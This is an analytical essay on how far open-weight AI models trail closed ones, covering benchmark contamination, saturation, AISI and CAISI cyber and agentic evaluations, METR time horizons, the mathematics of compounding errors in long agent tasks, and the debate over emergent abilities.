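A more serious problem is that new benchmarks could produce the same cycle even if the true gap never changed. A new test is hard and no developer has trained for it, so the leading company's advantage shows. Over the following months, developers train on similar tasks, scores approach the maximum and the measured gap narrows. When analysts move to newer tests, the gap seems to reopen. Cloutier and colleagues partly acknowledge this problem. Although Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 on their composite, they prefer Fable for daily work, partly because developers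 can train on imitations of public tests.

Private tests can help separate the two explanations, because developers find it harder to imitate questions they haven't seen. If open models really catch up as an era matures, the lag should shrink on private tests too. The lag on Ihle's private tests grew between R1's release and May 2026, a period that covers most of the reasoning era.

### Recognising a false trend

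Contamination affects the trend when it gets worse over time. A sign of this is a lag that shrinks on public tests but stays the same or grows on private ones. Ihle found that the lag grew on both, so contamination in his data may hide how large the lag is without reversing the trend. Any analyst with enough results can plot public and private tests separately, as he did, before combining them.

A test is *saturated* when the best models all score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. On CAISI's three mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 averages 97.3% and Claude Mythos Preview, a far stronger model, averages 97.4%. On PortBench they score 41.7% and 80.1%. GLM-5.2 even beats Mythos Preview on one of the mathematics tests, which has only 58 problems, so each is worth 1.7 points. As more tests in an average saturate, the score gap shrinks even though the models have not converged.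 An analyst should drop a test once the differences between leading models are smaller than its margin of error, or use an index such as the ECI that accounts for the difficulty of each test.

Changing the version of an index can produce an instant jump in the measured gap. In Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), dated 30 April, GPT-5.5 leads Kimi K2.6 by 60 to 54. On 16 June, after the index moved to version 4.1, it led by 55 to 43. The gap had doubled from 6 points to 12, though neither model had changed. Checking the scores of two old models is enough to catch this, because a published model's score should change only if the measurement does.

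Missing models can bias the measured lag in either direction. If nobody tests the closed model that would have reached a score first, a later closed model is counted instead and the lag looks too short. Security rules can cause this on private tests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the questions, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. If the missing model is open, a later open model is counted instead and the lag looks too long. In the comments on Ihle's study, a reader claimed that METR, whose test of long tasks is one of his eight private benchmarks, had not tested a Chinese model since November 2025. If so, that test could provide little evidence about the lag in 2026. A dated list of the important releases that each benchmark has skipped shows the direction of the error.

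A trend line fitted to too few crossings depends on one or two releases. Ihle's 110 crossings average only six or seven per benchmark over about three years, and a strong release such as R1 supplies several at once. An earlier study of WeirdML alone, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, warns that it extrapolates from very little data. A simple check is to remove one release at a time and see whether the line still slopes the same way.

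The starting date needs the same check, because a lag that merely fluctuated would seem to fall after any peak and rise after any low. The fall on yaroslavvb's chart begins at its highest point, DeepSeek-V3, and the rise on Ihle's begins around its lowest, R1, yet DeepSeek released the two models only 25 days apart. Epoch AI's average lag for the years up to October 2025 differed from its average for early 2026 by only half a month. There is therefore fairly good evidence, especially from private tests, that open models have fallen further behind since R1, but only weak evidence that they are further behind than they usually were before it.

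## Testing whether the gap is larger on agentic work

A flat average lag could hide open models that keep up on short questions and fall behind on long tasks. The suspicion that this is happening contains two claims:

- For the same open models on the same dates, the lag is longer on long tasks with tools than on short ones.
- The difference between those two lags is growing.

A single good comparison could refute the claim about length if it showed the same open models equally far behind on both kinds of task. Testing the claim about growth takes at least two comparisons, done at different times with the same tests. That claim fails if the difference between the two lags stays the same or shrinks. Both claims are about how many months behind open models are, so a wide gap in points on a long test isn't enough to establish either.

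### Short and long hacking tasks

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published the closest thing to a direct test, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave two open models short and long hacking tasks and looked for earlier closed models that had done equally well.

Each of the 70 short tasks tests a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. A technically minded novice could solve the 18 easiest, while the 8 hardest require ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

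For the long tasks, AISI built simulated networks in which a model must plan and carry out a whole attack. One network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI gave each model ten runs, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

| Open model | Level with, on short tasks | Lag | Level with, on "The Last Ones" | Lag |
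|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | At least 7 months |

Both open models were at least two months further behind on the long attack. Greater difficulty alone probably doesn't explain this, because GLM-5.2 matched the same closed models at all four difficulty levels of the short tasks.

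GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the attack and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan. Only the second explanation supports the claim about length. AISI also treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few networks, though the other networks gave broadly similar results. It did no special tuning for the open models, so it may have slightly overestimated all four lags.

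The lags are also coarse. GLM-5.2's two results differ by the time between two successive Anthropic models, so a modest change in its score could have removed the difference. A task that allows 2.5 million tokens is already moderately long, so AISI compared moderately long work with very long work. Its results are weak evidence about questions that a model answers in one reply.

AISI's figures don't show whether the difference in lag between short tasks and simulated networks has grown. In its internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind in hacking, and the lag has since fallen to between 4 and 7 months. But AISI gives a single range for 2025 that doesn't separate the two kinds of task, so the difference between them could have grown or shrunk.

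A later result suggests that the lag on the long attack is also falling. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). Assuming the same token limit, Kimi K3 was therefore about level with a closed model released five to six months before Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights. Six weeks earlier, GLM-5.2 had been nearly seven months behind on the same attack. This is only one model on one network, but a growing lag would produce the opposite result.

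### CAISI's tests of Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models

CAISI tests models on a wider range of subjects. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released on 6 November 2025, gives an earlier view of the same question. CAISI compared the model with Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, and GPT-5, from August:

| Test | Type of task | Kimi K2 Thinking | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
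| CVE-Bench (hacking) | Agentic | 50.5% | 66.7% | 65.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | Agentic | 40.0% | 46.9% | 73.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | Agentic | 56.2% | 66.7% | 63.0% |
| GPQA (science) | Short | 83.8% | 78.8% | 86.9% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Short | 84.3% | 66.7% | 91.9% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Short | 93.1% | 82.2% | 91.8% |

Kimi K2 Thinking had not caught up with Opus 4 on any of the three agentic tests, so it was more than five and a half months behind on all of them. It had passed Opus 4 on the short tests, and GPT-5 on one of them. Opus 4 was much weaker at mathematics than at programming, so comparing with it alone would exaggerate the contrast, but Kimi also trailed GPT-5 on every agentic test. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss fits the pattern less well, because it beat Opus 4 on Cybench, an agentic test, and lost to it on GPQA, a short one.

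CAISI's results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro show why such a pattern is hard to interpret. Agentic tests are often private, and the lag is longer on private tests whatever the type of task. Sorting CAISI's tests both ways separates the two effects. The figures are DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score minus that of Claude Opus 4.6, in percentage points:

| | Public tests | Private or semi-private tests |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | +2 (average of five tests) | −17 (ARC-AGI-2) |
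| Agentic tasks | −5 (SWE-bench Verified), −14 (CTF-Archive-Diamond, partly estimated) | −16 (PortBench) |

The largest shortfall is on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles require no long work with tools, so agentic work made no visible difference on the private tests. It did make a difference on the public tests, but on four of the five short ones the leading models score too close to the maximum for a large gap to appear. The fifth, FrontierScience, left room for a large gap, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro was two points ahead. All these gaps are measured in points, which need not match lags in months.

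CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was six months behind overall but only four months behind in hacking, which CAISI tests entirely with agents. This is the reverse of what the claim about length predicts, probably because these hacking tasks are fairly short. CAISI stopped each run after 300 messages on one test and the equivalent of a million tokens on the other, whereas AISI allowed 100 million tokens on its simulated network. CAISI's four-month gap agrees with AISI's result for short hacking tasks.

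The subject of a test can affect the gap as much as the test's length. Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind on questions about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. GLM-5.2 was also about seven months behind on a simulated 20-hour attack. According to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek's technical paper compares both V4's reasoning and its agentic abilities with the same closed models, which were about half a year old.

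### METR's time horizons

METR, a research nonprofit, measures task length explicitly. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how this is estimated. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It runs a model six times on each task, fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

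According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla used these measurements to estimate that closed models can complete tasks of 8 to 12 hours and that open models are 4.4 months behind. The length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If these estimates are right, the lag on long tasks is about the same as on general indices, and it is shrinking quickly. Open models take 1.6 months less for each doubling than closed models did, so a 4.4-month lag would disappear in about 11 months.

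The data on open models is weak. METR's log of updates up to 8 May 2026 lists DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, several Qwen models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, but no open model after November 2025. Unless METR measured more open models over the summer, Mozilla's figure for 2026 is extrapolated from the trend in 2025.

A rough calculation that uses no open model from 2026 gives the same answer. Kimi K2 Thinking had a time horizon of 58 minutes. If that horizon doubled every 3.9 months from the model's release, it would reach about five and a half hours by 1 September 2026, when Mozilla's data end. An open model 4.4 months behind closed models with horizons of 8 to 12 hours would have a horizon of roughly 4.6 to 6.9 hours. Mozilla's 4.4-month lag is therefore about what you would expect if open models had kept improving at their earlier rate.

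Open models look further behind in METR's measurements than on general ability. METR's estimates put Kimi K2 Thinking about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out more than eight months earlier, in February 2025. Epoch AI put the average lag on general ability at the time at about three and a half months. DeepSeek-R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 in reasoning but was only marginally better than DeepSeek-V3 on METR's tasks, according to PulseAugur's *METR*, a machine-written summary of METR's evaluations. These results support the claim about length for 2025.

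Time horizons are too imprecise to support much more than this. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*), which covers more than 20 months of progress at one doubling every 5.5 months. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes the abilities relevant to AI research as getting harder to measure.

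A model's time horizon also depends on the tasks used to measure it. GPT-5's was 2 hours 18 minutes on METR's original set of tasks and 3 hours 34 minutes on the current one. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimates only 14 of the 33 models measured before, none of them Chinese, according to *louismegatron's Shortform*. Comparing Kimi's 58 minutes on the old tasks with a closed model's horizon on the new ones therefore overstates the lag.

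### Terminal-Bench and longer programming tasks

Some agentic tests show a very short lag. The testing firm vals.ai runs every model on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the same harness. Tom's Hardware reports that GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored within a point of each other on that test, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored roughly four points higher. Opus 4.7 was released between February, when Opus 4.6 came out, and 8 May, so GLM-5.2 was one to four months behind it, no longer than its lag on AISI's short tasks.

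This does not mean that GLM-5.2 had caught up with the frontier. By 11 September, GPT-6 Astra led the same leaderboard with 87.3%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 85.0%. Mozilla captioned its chart "the gap resets every release cycle." The frontier also consists of only two companies' models. GLM-5.2 was better at agentic tasks than any model Google then offered, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*.

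Cloutier and colleagues found that in the agent era Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which also counts against a long agentic lag. They used four tests, covering command-line work, web research, banking customer service and software engineering, and ran most of them with the software and hardware in use when each open model came out. They did not give the same models short tests, so we can't tell from their figures whether the agentic lag was longer or shorter than the lag on other work.

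GLM-5.2 fell much further behind Opus 4.8 on larger programming projects. Inc. Russia reports that it scored 48.9 on NL2Repo, against 69.7 for Opus 4.8, and 13 on SWE-Marathon, against 26. These tests involve large code repositories and a project the agent must finish. The two models were only about four points apart on Terminal-Bench, so the gap appears to widen within agentic work as projects get bigger. Converting these scores into months would require results from older closed models.

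### Making the comparison fair

An agent's score depends on many choices that hardly matter for a single question. If those choices favour closed models, open models will look further behind on long tasks even when they are not.

The harness sometimes matters little. Kimi K3 scored 67.5 on DeepSWE in Moonshot AI's own harness and 67.3 in a common one, according to Tabbit. But small differences in setup can matter more. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on the hacking test ExploitBench in CAISI's report of 8 July and 24% in the joint assessment with AISI two weeks later. CAISI also warns that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its instructions, harness and token budget.

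A shared harness shows which model is more capable under the same conditions, but not which product works better, because a company may have built a better harness for its own model. Cloutier and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.5 on their tests but was less pleasant to use, partly because its harness, Codex, was still crude. A fair test should run each model in the shared harness and again in the best one available for it, and report both scores.

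A token limit penalises models that need more tokens. Snowflake, a data company, gave GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 the same 103 data-processing tasks. According to Inc. Russia, GLM-5.2 used 860 million tokens and Opus used 439 million. Under a tight limit, GLM-5.2 might run out of tokens before finishing work it could otherwise do.

CAISI tries to make its limits comparable by weighting tokens. Each output token counts fully, each new input token counts 23%, and every input token, including those the model reads again, counts another 2%. A run with 200,000 output tokens, 500,000 new input tokens and 10 million input tokens in total therefore uses 200,000 + 115,000 + 200,000 = 515,000 weighted tokens of its budget. This is better than a plain count, which would give full weight to the earlier work an agent rereads at nearly every step.

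The best check is to raise the token limit and see whether the ranking changes. AISI did this for its short tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and using a fuller set of 96 tasks. The open models still matched the same closed ones, which makes the four- and five-month lags more credible. The equivalent test for "The Last Ones" would be to give GLM-5.2 several hundred million tokens and see whether it gets past step 11.

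Reasoning effort is part of the budget too. According to thezvi's *On Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI ran Kimi K3 at maximum effort for all its published scores, and the model typically used far more tokens than Claude Fable 5 uses on similar tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that on a test of office work, Kimi K3 writes 120,000 tokens and takes 83 turns per task, up from 42,000 tokens and 54 turns for Kimi K2.6. It also takes about two and a half times as long as Fable 5. Some of Kimi K3's improvement may therefore come from working longer on each task.

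**Context length.** A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and this limit is called its context length. GLM-5.2's is a million tokens. A long agent run can exceed that, and the harness must then delete or summarise earlier work. If it drops a password that the agent found at step 5, the agent may fail at step 12 for a reason unrelated to its hacking ability. A tester should first give every model the same context length and the same method of summarising, then repeat the test with each model's maximum context length.

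**Hosting provider.** Closed models run on servers their developers have chosen, but testers of open models must pick a host or install the model themselves. METR ran Kimi K2 Thinking through the hosting company Novita AI. METR's tasks are private, so it needs a host that keeps no data, which may rule out the best host. CAISI installs open models itself, and it checked its copy of GLM-5.2 by reproducing Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026, which both consist of short questions. That check could miss a fault in how the installation handles tool calls, and such a fault could ruin a long run, so a tester should also reproduce at least one published agentic score.

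Open models are often so much cheaper than closed ones that comparing them on one attempt each is unrealistic. AISI spent about $85 on a full run of "The Last Ones" with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It estimated that a run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the price of one Opus run would cover 71 DeepSeek runs.

In Snowflake's test, Opus 4.7 led GLM-5.2 by 53.7% to 47.6% on the first attempt, but after three attempts the scores were 67% and 66%. One session cost $2.14 with Opus and $1.12 with GLM-5.2, even though GLM-5.2 used more tokens. A company that can automatically check results for correctness would lose little by choosing GLM-5.2, but one that can't would have to judge the models by their first attempts.

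Extra attempts help less than they seem to. louismegatron calculated from METR's data that two runs of a leading Chinese model usually match one run of its American rival. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, so a model with a 50% success rate would succeed at least once in two attempts 75% of the time. But METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of the tasks about as long as its time horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, a second attempt raises its overall success rate from 50% to only 58%. A fair test should actually run the extra attempts and plot success against total cost.

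### Verdict on the two claims

Open models are probably further behind on very long agentic tasks than on short ones. AISI's comparison is the best evidence because it used the same models and the same subject, and the difference was at least two months for both models. CAISI's and METR's results for Kimi K2 Thinking agree with it. Contrary results come mostly from public tests of shorter agentic work, so they are stronger evidence against a larger gap on agentic tasks in general than against one that appears as tasks get very long. No tester has yet kept all conditions equal, and the true difference could be smaller than two months.

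There is no good evidence that the difference is growing. The overall lag that AISI measures in hacking has fallen since 2025, and Kimi K3 trailed by less on "The Last Ones" than GLM-5.2 did. Dborin's calculation that open models have nearly caught up in coding is also evidence against growth, though many of those coding tasks are short. These results can't rule out growth, because none of them tracks short and long tasks separately over time. Testing each new leading open model on both AISI's short tasks and its simulated networks would show within a few releases whether the difference is growing in hacking.

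## How gradual improvement makes an agent suddenly useful

A long task gives an agent many chances to fail, which may partly explain why GLM-5.2 kept up on short hacking tasks but stalled on a 20-hour attack. For the same reason, a model that makes slightly fewer mistakes can finish much longer tasks, so it may be worth using for work that its predecessor couldn't do a few months earlier.

### How small gains compound

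Suppose that a task has n steps, that an agent gets each step right with probability p, and that one mistake ruins the task. If the steps are independent of each other, then

chance of finishing the task = p^n

| Success per step | Chance of finishing 20 steps | Longest task finished at least half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 6 steps |
| 95% | 36% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | 692 steps |

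The last column comes from setting p^n to 0.5 and solving for n, which gives n = ln(0.5)/ln(p). When p is close to 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task an agent can finish. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a score on single-step questions, but it lets the agent finish tasks ten times as long.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that progress can appear to be slowing on a benchmark of short questions while the tasks an agent can complete keep getting longer. To go from 10-step tasks to 20-step tasks, an agent must raise its success rate per step from 93.3% to 96.6%. Doubling again to 40 steps takes about half that increase, and doubling to 80 takes about a quarter.

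### The half-life model

Real work doesn't divide neatly into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, counts minutes of human working time instead. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes. Statisticians call this a constant *hazard rate*, and it produces the same curve as radioactive decay:

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, and T is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that can do a day's work may be unable to do two days' work just by continuing. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

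The 80% time horizon follows from setting S(t) to 0.8:

t = T × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 × T

The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon. As a check, an agent with an 80% chance of completing each task completes three in a row 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of the time. By the same calculation, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

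METR's measurements show a wider gap between the 50% and 80% horizons than the half-life model predicts. In its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 50% horizons are four to six times as long as the 80% horizons. For six closed models from November 2025 to April 2026, the ratio ranges from about four to ten, based on figures in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Claude Opus 4.6 has the largest ratio, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of nearly four hours for it.

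Part of this difference comes from the curve that METR fits. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, on which the curve predicts almost certain success, and fitting those failures makes the whole curve shallower. METR (2026) tested the effect in March by counting all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours, so the ratio between them fell from ten to about four.

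Another possible cause is that the hazard rate changes during a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, which allows for this:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here λ sets the timescale and κ sets how the hazard rate changes. When κ is 1, this is the half-life model. When κ is below 1, an agent that has survived the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail in each later minute. Hamilton estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and 0.37 for people. With κ at 0.6, the 80% horizon would be about 15% of the 50% horizon, close to many of METR's figures. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted this result and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate.

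Ord may have given up the constant hazard rate too soon, because tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard rate on every task, with a half-life of 1 hour on half of its tasks and 10 hours on the rest. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is about 156 minutes and its 80% horizon about 38 minutes, a ratio of about four, even though its hazard rate never falls during a task. The agent fails many short tasks because some of them are hard for it, and nearly all its successes on long tasks are on the easy ones. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper, and Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like METR's can't rule it out.

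Repeated runs can help show whether the hazard rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a comparable two-hour task, because either way the agent gets through two hours of work. If both runs succeed more often than that, the second hour must be riskier than the first. When Zhao made this comparison with METR's data, no model showed a clearly falling hazard rate. In the older of two data sets, all five of the strongest models showed signs of a rising one. Most of the strongest models in the newer data set did too, but not when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people. A rising rate could also mean that a task twice as long is more than twice as hard.

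Planning should use a measured 80% horizon rather than one estimated with the rule of a third. Nobody has a reliable figure for the 99% horizon. For Opus 4.6, the half-life model gives about 10 minutes, while extending METR's own curve gives about 20 seconds. METR publishes neither figure, and METR (2026) estimates that a proper measurement would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length.

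### When delegation pays

Whether a success rate is good enough depends on what the user saves and loses. Take a task that would occupy a person for 60 minutes. Instructing an agent and checking its work takes 10 minutes. If the agent fails, cleaning up costs another 20 minutes, and the person then has to do the task anyway. A success therefore saves 50 minutes and a failure loses 30:

average gain = 50p − 30(1 − p) = 80p − 30 minutes

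Delegation pays when p is above 30/80, or 0.375, so an agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still be worth using. If a failure costs 90 minutes instead of 20, the gain is 150p − 100 minutes, and delegation pays only above 0.67. In general,

break-even p = (instructing and checking time + cost of failure) / (human time + cost of failure)

A user can convert the price of running the agent into minutes and add it to the checking time.

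METR warned in a January note that people can't necessarily delegate every task shorter than a model's 50% horizon, because some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more. By the formula above, a one-hour task reaches that level when a failure adds about 40 hours of work, perhaps because the agent deleted a database. The required success rate also rises if instructing and checking take longer. At 45 minutes instead of 10, the break-even point for the original task rises from 0.375 to 0.81. If they take the full hour, even a perfect agent saves no time.

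Combining this rule with compounding shows how many tasks can become worth delegating at once. Suppose that checking time and the cost of failure grow in proportion to the task, so that the break-even point is 37.5% at every length. The table gives the chance of finishing tasks of five lengths:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps | 40 steps | 60 steps | Worth delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
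| 95% | 60% | 36% | 21% | 13% | 5% | 10 steps only |
| 97% | 74% | 54% | 40% | 30% | 16% | Up to 30 steps |
| 98% | 82% | 67% | 55% | 45% | 30% | Up to 40 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 74% | 67% | 55% | All five |

Someone whose tasks mostly take 20 or 30 steps would have little use for the agent in the first row but could give most of their work to the one in the second, even though the two differ by two percentage points per step.

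The time saved still grows smoothly. On the one-hour task, a success rate of 40% saves an average of 2 minutes, 54% saves 13 and 82% saves 35. An agent that has only just passed the break-even point is barely worth using, and many people won't notice the change. Habits are more likely to change suddenly when a new model goes well past that point or passes it on many kinds of task at once.

Some evidence suggests that real tasks are bunched closely enough in difficulty for this to happen. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's 228 tasks to estimate how difficult each one is for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but outside that range it rises steadily with length. A modest improvement could therefore bring most tasks in that range within reach at about the same time. The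 time horizon would also jump, because going from 3 minutes to 30 requires much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The strongest models' 50% horizons had passed this range by early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 59 minutes. Their 80% horizons passed it later, rising from 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. METR measured the two models on different versions of its task set, so the comparison is rough, but people who needed 80% reliability may have seen many short tasks become feasible during 2025.

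### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers were arguing about sudden jumps in language models' abilities before agents were widely used. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They argued that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. If that were always true of dangerous abilities, a developer could train a larger model and find without warning that it had one.

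Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Their explanation uses the same compounding formula. If a five-digit answer earns credit only when every digit is right, the score is roughly p^5, where p is the chance of getting each digit right. Even if p rises smoothly, the score stays near zero while p is low and then climbs steeply.

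Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic problems with GPT-3 models of different sizes. When they counted wrong digits instead of marking whole answers right or wrong, the same outputs showed steady improvement. With enough extra questions, even the small models scored above chance under all-or-nothing scoring. The researchers also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They concede that the digits in an answer are not really independent, but the formula still matched the general shape of the results.

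This criticism does not apply to every jump. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can solve only with a minimum number of layers. Changing how the model is scored does not remove this requirement. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that smoother scoring removes some jumps but not others. For example, training the same model several times from different random starting points can produce two separate clusters of results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the question as contested.

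A jump in scores that comes from all-or-nothing scoring can reflect a real jump in usefulness, because users often judge work the same way. A payment sent to an account number with one wrong digit doesn't arrive, and a program with one faulty line may not run. Other work is still useful when partly right, such as a report that needs an hour of corrections, and its value rises more smoothly than a pass-or-fail score.

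The choice of score also affects how much warning a benchmark gives. Under the compounding formula, an agent with 90% success per step finishes a 60-step task about 0.2% of the time, and one with 95% finishes it about 5% of the time. On a benchmark of 50 such tasks, the weaker agent would probably score zero and the stronger one might pass two or three, so the scores would barely change even though the error rate had halved. Recording how far each agent got would show the improvement clearly, which is why AISI's count of steps completed on "The Last Ones" is more informative than the number of finished attacks.

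### Carrying out thousands of steps

Sinha and colleagues tested compounding directly with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number. On every turn they supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. A model with a constant 99% success rate per turn would have had about a 50% chance of reaching turn 68 without one.

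The success rate per step was therefore falling as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues altered the record of earlier turns. Large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 if all the earlier answers were correct, but they did worse the more wrong answers the record contained. A model's earlier mistakes make new ones more likely. For such a model, p^n overestimates the chance of completing a long task, because it uses the same success rate for step 100 as for step 1.

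Reasoning in writing before each answer removed this weakness in the Qwen3 models, whose accuracy at turn 100 held up even when every earlier answer was wrong. It also let models do far more in a single reply. When reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% success, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5's success rate per number would be about 99.99% and Claude Sonnet 4's about 99.95%. Few benchmarks could detect a difference of 0.04 percentage points, but it corresponds to a task five times as long.

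Adding up numbers is much simpler than real work, where an agent chooses among many possible actions and several plans may be correct. Sinha and colleagues regard success on their test as necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. But they also found the harmful effect of earlier mistakes in more realistic agent benchmarks, including one where the agent shops on a website.

### Repairs, predictable failures and different users

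The formula p^n also counts every mistake as fatal, although agents can often repair their own. If an agent notices and fixes a share r of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r). With p at 95% and r at 80%, that rate is 99%, and the chance of finishing 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. A benchmark of single steps would not show this improvement, because the agent makes as many mistakes as before. METR's original paper compared failed runs by GPT-4 and a later model, and found that the later model was much better at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating an action that hadn't worked.

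Repeated attempts at the same task also tend to have the same outcome, as they did for GPT-5. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that the outcomes matched in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. A user who learns which tasks an agent can do may therefore benefit from it long before its average success rate reaches the break-even point.

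Suppose an agent completes 40 of someone's 100 one-hour tasks. With the original costs, delegating all 100 saves 200 minutes. If the person can recognise the 40 in advance and delegates only those, they save 2,000 minutes. At a success rate of 30%, delegating everything would lose 600 minutes, but delegating only the right 30 tasks would save 1,500. People who can pick tasks this well will start using agents earlier and hand over more work gradually, so their habits may never change abruptly.

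Differences between users spread adoption out further. If everybody had a break-even point of 37.5%, a rise from 95% to 97% per step would make 20-step tasks worth delegating for everyone at once. Suppose instead that break-even points are spread evenly between 30% and 90%. The share of people who gain from delegating those tasks then rises more gradually:

| Success per step | Chance of finishing 20 steps | Share of users who gain |
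|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 10% |
| 97% | 54% | 41% |
| 98% | 67% | 61% |
| 99% | 82% | 86% |

Although the agent doesn't become useful to everyone at once, an improvement of four points per step takes it from being useful to a small minority of users to being useful to a large majority. Most people will describe this as a jump if the improvement arrives within a few months, but few will if it takes two years. The first users to switch should be those who can easily check the agent's work and for whom its mistakes do little harm. Programmers are often in this position because they can catch many errors with automatic tests and undo bad changes. The coding agents of November 2025, such as Claude Opus 4.5, are therefore a natural place to look for a step change.

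## Checking whether benchmarks registered the coding-agent threshold of November 2025

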